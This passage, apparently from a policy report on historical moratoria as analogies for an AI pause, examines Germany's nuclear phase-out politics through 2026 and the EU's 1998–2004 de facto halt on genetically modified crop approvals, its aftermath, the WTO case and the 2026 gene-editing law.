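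In a 2015 survey cited by Jarvis and colleagues, more than 81% of people in Germany favored the nuclear exit. Opinion shifted mostly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut its gas supplies to Germany, which drove up energy prices. Chancellor Olaf Scholz responded by keeping the last three reactors open for an extra three and a half months, until April 15, 2023.

Many of the Germans who opposed that date still accepted the exit. *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants* (Kyllmann, 2023) reports a YouGov poll that offered three choices: 33% wanted to run the reactors indefinitely, 32% wanted to run them for a limited time, and 26% wanted to close them. In a February survey by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the CDU, 71% wanted to continue using nuclear power and 29% wanted to end it (American Nuclear Society, *German public supports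 nuclear power*, 2023). The 71% probably includes many people who would have chosen a limited extension if the foundation had offered one.

The government closed the reactors anyway, at little political risk. Infratest dimap's *ARD-DeutschlandTREND April 2023* (2023) found that 17% of Germans named energy supply as one of the country's most important problems, slightly fewer than in the winter. Most opponents of the closure also supported parties other than the Greens and Social Democrats, which held most of the governing coalition's seats. Statista's *Opinion on nuclear power phase-out in Germany April 2023, by political affiliation* (2023) found that only those two parties' voters favored the exit. The Free Democrats, the third coalition partner, wanted a longer extension but did not get one.

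The utilities didn't ask for one either, even those that had fought the 2011 moratorium in court. By 2023 they had built their plans around the exit. They had reassigned staff, ended contracts with suppliers and run short of fuel, and they preferred the certainty of a fixed closing date.

Most Germans still opposed the exit a year after the last closures, according to Eulerpool's *Majority of Germans against nuclear phase-out*. Household electricity prices had fallen by 17%, so people did not see their bills rise after the closures. The economist Veronika Grimm estimated that prices would have been another 8% to 12% lower if the three reactors had kept running, but people are unlikely to be angry about a saving they never received.

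### Regret without a reversal

Politicians now criticize the exit more openly than they did when it had majority support. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, called it "a serious strategic mistake", according to Foro Nuclear's *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026). He blamed "preceding German governments", which spread the responsibility between his own party and its rivals. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, used similar words in March. She was a minister in Merkel's cabinet when it decided on the exit. The anger is directed at the permanent exit, and few critics single out the three-month moratorium.

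No German government has reversed the phase-out. Merz said in March 2026 that the decision was "irreversible", though Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) reports that members of his own party disagreed. In June a group of former plant managers told the government that restarting reactors was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

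The main obstacle to a return to nuclear power is political. Merz's coalition partners, the Social Democrats, reject nuclear power, so he would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which he has ruled out working with, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026). The AfD has campaigned for nuclear power for years, which may have made mainstream parties less willing to consider a return. If a party that others refuse to work with became the main opponent of an AI pause, the pause could outlast its public support in the same way.

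Germany's exit looked more isolated by the end of 2026. Spain had planned to close its reactors, partly following Germany's example, but conservative parties that favor nuclear power won its election in late November. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) describes Germany as the big remaining question. Crews are already dismantling its old plants, so each year of delay makes a restart more expensive. A paused AI company could store its models at almost no cost, but would have more trouble keeping its researchers.

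## The European halt on genetically modified crops, 1998 to 2004

From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, which are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory. No law required this. The EU wrote much stricter rules during this time, and the halt formally ended, unlike Germany's nuclear moratorium. But most people still didn't want to eat GM crops afterward, and European farmers have planted very few.

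### How approvals stopped without a law

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Officials had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. That autumn, the first GM soybeans reached European ports. The American company Monsanto had altered them to survive its weedkiller, and the EU had approved them for import in April. Exporters mixed them with ordinary soybeans, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. The soybeans had nothing to do with BSE, but people had just learned not to rely on official assurances about food.

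The EU had approved 18 GM plants by the end of 1998, according to a timeline published by Enviweb, a Czech environmental news site. The last were two carnations, modified for color and longer vase life. When environment ministers met in Luxembourg on June 24 and 25, 1999, France and Greece asked for a formal moratorium. The other ministers refused after more than 20 hours of talks, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). The EU had no legal power to impose a ban, as BioWorld reported, so governments put declarations in the minutes instead.

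Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary document, reproduces two of these declarations. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg promised to have new authorizations suspended until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Seven other countries, including Germany and Spain, promised not to authorize any GM product until someone had shown that it did not harm health or the environment.

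The first five governments could block approvals by themselves. They held 30 of the 87 votes shared by the EU's 15 governments, and 26 were enough to block a crop because approval took 62. When governments could not agree, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could legally approve a crop on its own. It chose not to, presumably to avoid overruling so many governments on food safety.

Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, described the result as "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to India Environment Portal's *Moratorium on GMOS*. The vagueness let governments avoid a firm choice, and The Independent reported that France wanted a declaration that would also protect them from lawsuits. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* reports that the EU's environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, wrote to several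 governments after the meeting. France was leading calls for a moratorium while the Commission was reviewing requests from France to approve new GM products.

The halt did not take away any products consumers already had. Importers could still bring in approved strains of GM maize and soybeans, although Reuters (1999) reported that many were avoiding American crops because their customers did not want GM ingredients.

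### Five years to write the rules

Governments agreed on the outline of a new approval law at the same Luxembourg meeting. Approvals would last at most ten years, companies would have to make each GM product traceable, and officials could consider ethics as well as science, according to edie's *EU*. The final version, Directive 2001/18, passed in March 2001 and took effect in October 2002. It also required companies to monitor GM crops for harm after approval.

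Several times, the Commission expected the halt to end and governments refused:

- At a meeting in Paris in 2000, the five countries that had begun the halt also demanded rules on who would pay for environmental damage, BioWorld reported. They had not made this a condition in 1999.
- That December, negotiators agreed on the new approval law. The new environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, had expected the halt to end by then, but governments wanted to see further proposals first, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*, from a group that campaigns against GM crops.
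- In July 2001 the Commission proposed rules on labeling and tracing. Ministers still refused on October 29 to resume approvals, according to BioWorld.
- In October 2002 they refused again after failing to agree on those rules, as GMWatch's *EU member states refuse to reconsider the moratorium* (2002) reports.

Matthew Barnett's prediction that officials will keep extending a pause fits these years fairly well. But the halt ended, because its main conditions were laws that politicians knew how to write. If the EU had adopted the other seven countries' condition and taken it literally, approvals might never have resumed, since nobody can demonstrate that a crop will never do harm.

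The EU gradually met the conditions. In 2002 it created the European Food Safety Authority, an agency whose scientists assess the risks of food, including GM crops. The Commission and national governments still make the final decisions. Officials hoped that an agency with no role in promoting farming or trade would regain some of the trust they had lost over BSE.

The EU adopted two more regulations in September 2003, and they took effect in April 2004. One covered the approval of GM food and animal feed. The other required companies to tell each buyer that a product contained GM material and to keep the records for five years. Food makers had to label any ingredient that was more than 0.9% GM, even an oil in which no laboratory could detect altered DNA. Most imported GM crops went into animal feed, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten it needed no label.

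On May 19, 2004, the Commission approved a GM sweet corn from the Swiss company Syngenta. Governments had again failed to agree, and this time the Commission used its power to decide without them. The approval let companies import the corn as food but did not let farmers plant it.

### Approvals resumed, but planting didn't

Several countries kept their own bans even after the new laws gave them the labeling and tracing rules they had asked for. A safeguard clause let a country temporarily ban an approved GM product if it had new evidence of a risk, and several had used the clause for years. In June 2005 the Commission tried to make five countries lift eight of these bans, but governments voted down all eight proposals. According to Times Higher Education's *GMOs*, this was the first time a large enough majority had formed to reject a Commission proposal on GM products.

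Imports recovered much better. The EU authorized 34 GM products between August 2003 and December 2010, according to WTO (2010), a World Trade Organization news item. Most were for food and feed. European livestock farmers relied heavily on imported soybeans, so they and the feed companies had a reason to press for these approvals. Few European farmers pressed as hard for the right to plant GM crops.

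Farmers in the EU have grown only one GM crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize that Monsanto developed and the EU approved in 1998. In 2013, the peak year, they planted about 150,000 hectares of it, nearly all in Spain. That was less than a thousandth of the roughly 175 million hectares of GM crops planted worldwide that year. In 2010 the EU approved a second crop for planting, a potato that the German chemical company BASF had developed to make industrial starch. BASF stopped selling it two years later because hardly anyone wanted it.

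In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make national governments allow GM crops to be grown. A new law let each country ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show that the crop was dangerous. By that October, 17 countries and four regions had used the law to opt out. The halt had ended for imports but continued for cultivation in most of the EU, with a firmer legal basis than in 1999.

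### Did the rules restore trust?

The five governments had justified the halt partly by the "need to restore public and market confidence". The EU's Eurobarometer surveys provide a rough test of whether the new rules restored that confidence. In seven surveys on biotechnology between 1991 and 2010, pollsters regularly asked Europeans whether it would improve people's way of life over the next 20 years, have no effect, or make things worse.

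The share of Europeans who expected biotechnology to improve things fell during the 1990s to a low of 41% in 1999, according to CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds*. By 2005 it had recovered to 52%, about the same as in 1991. In 2010 it was 53%, but more people than before thought biotechnology would make things worse.

Most of the decline came before the halt, so the halt can't have caused it. The recovery came while the EU was writing its rules and just after they took effect, as governments had hoped. But memories of BSE were also fading, and "biotechnology" covers medicines as well as food. Someone who became more hopeful about gene therapy would count as more optimistic even if their view of genetically modified crops hadn't changed.

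Opinion of GM food did not recover in the same way. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) found that the share of people who agreed that society should encourage GM food fell unevenly between 1996 and 2010. By 2010 opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one on average, and no country had a majority in favor. Safety was the main concern, followed by a lack of benefits.

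By 2005 Europeans had more confidence in how the EU regulated biotechnology, but the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* found no evidence that this affected whether people intended to buy GM food. Shoppers had little to gain from eating GM crops, however well officials checked the risks, because most of the crops helped farmers control weeds and insects. The labels also mattered less than their designers had hoped, because many supermarkets and food companies had already removed GM ingredients and did not want to sell products with a GM label.

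The halt could have made people more suspicious by suggesting that GM food was dangerous. In 2010 support tended to be low in the older EU countries that had banned GM crops and high in countries that grew them. The bans may have alarmed people, but governments are also more likely to ban what their voters already dislike. Denmark counts against the first explanation, because it was one of the five countries that started the halt but had relatively high support for GM food in 2010 and was an exception to the general decline in support.

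AI companies would have an advantage over seed companies because many AI customers can see what they gain from the product. Rules written during an AI pause might therefore do more to reassure people who already want to use AI, but the European surveys give little reason to expect them to win over people who see no use for it.

### What companies did

European research on GM crops shrank quickly. Companies and universities must notify the authorities before they test a GM plant outdoors, and the number of notifications fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. The halt did not forbid these trials, but companies had little reason to pay for years of testing if they did not expect to sell the crop, and protesters were destroying some of the trial plots.

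In January 2012, more than seven years after the halt ended, BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof, in Germany, to North Carolina. It also stopped developing GM crops meant only for European farmers. The company blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe. It cut about 140 jobs in Europe but kept some research in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium. The next year Monsanto said it would withdraw most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU.

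This supports part of Nora Belrose's prediction that an AI pause in some countries would send investment to others. GM crops also kept spreading outside Europe. Farmers worldwide planted about 28 million hectares in 1998 and 81 million in 2004, so the European halt did not cause a global collapse in funding.

It is much harder to say how much of Europe's loss came from the halt. BASF left nearly eight years after approvals had resumed. If missing rules had been the only problem, companies should have returned once the EU wrote them. Weak demand and continued national bans are a better explanation, and both might have driven companies away even without the halt. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* reports that the plaintiffs in a recent lawsuit over gene editing, who want strict rules, attribute the near absence of GM crops in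 Europe to opposition from consumers and the market.

### The case at the World Trade Organization

The halt also angered countries that exported GM crops. In May 2003 the United States and Canada requested formal talks with the EU, the first step in a trade dispute, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. Argentina brought a similar complaint. The talks failed, and in August the World Trade Organization (WTO) set up a panel to judge the case.

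WTO members may regulate food and crops to protect health, but they must base safety measures on a risk assessment and complete approval procedures without "undue delay". The three countries challenged the general halt, the delays to particular products, and the national bans. The EU denied that a general moratorium existed, which it could do only because governments had never passed a law to create one.

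The panel's ruling, published in September 2006, found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, and that this had caused undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in the case (WTO, 2006). Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, from a group that favors GM crops, notes that the panel also ruled against nine national bans in six countries. The EU's own scientists had already assessed the products and found the risks acceptable, and the countries had no risk assessments to justify their bans.

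The panel objected to officials leaving applications undecided for years, and it did not accept waiting for better laws as an excuse. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe or whether the EU's approval system was legal. A government that kept foreign AI models off its market by never deciding whether to approve them might face a similar complaint, though many AI products are services and come under different trade rules.

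The case had little practical effect on European farms. The EU had resumed approvals more than two years before the ruling. The threat of losing probably helped, although the new rules had also just taken effect. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. In December 2010, the United States was still complaining that the EU had approved nothing since August, and the US trade office (USTR) still lists the dispute as pending.

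### The new law on gene-edited plants

The laws that ended the halt later slowed gene editing in crops, which hardly anyone had in mind when the laws were written. CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that dates from 2012, can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with such techniques came under the GM law of 2001, so a company needed the same approval for a small edit as for adding a gene from a bacterium.

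The Commission proposed separate rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament gave final approval to them on June 17, 2026. The law covers edits to a plant's existing genes and the transfer of genes between plants that could breed naturally. It divides these plants into two categories, as EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) explains:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
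|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Limited changes that could have come from conventional breeding | More extensive or complex changes |
| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorization |
| Labels | Seed bags only | Full labeling and tracing |
| Can a country refuse to grow it? | No | Yes |

Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot go in category 1, so the traits of the best-known GM crops stay under strict rules. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. According to the European Commission, the law also leaves older kinds of GM plants, which carry genes from unrelated species, under the existing rules. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no easier route to approval.

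The distinction roughly matches European opinion in a 2010 poll, in which 55% supported modifying apples with genes from the same or closely related plants and 33% supported using genes from other organisms. The rules took another 16 years to reflect this difference, whereas American health officials had relaxed their rules for recombinant DNA in laboratories within three years.

The law came into force on July 16, 2026, but will not apply until July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules. The Commission still has to specify what information companies must provide and how officials will check it. It collected comments on both in September.

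Slovakia and a group led by German organic plant breeders have filed separate court cases to overturn the law, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he was worried about the effects on health and accused the law's supporters of caring only about business, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers, wants Austria to join the Slovak case because Austria voted against the law. If the court struck the law down, gene-edited plants would stay under the rules that Europe wrote during the halt.
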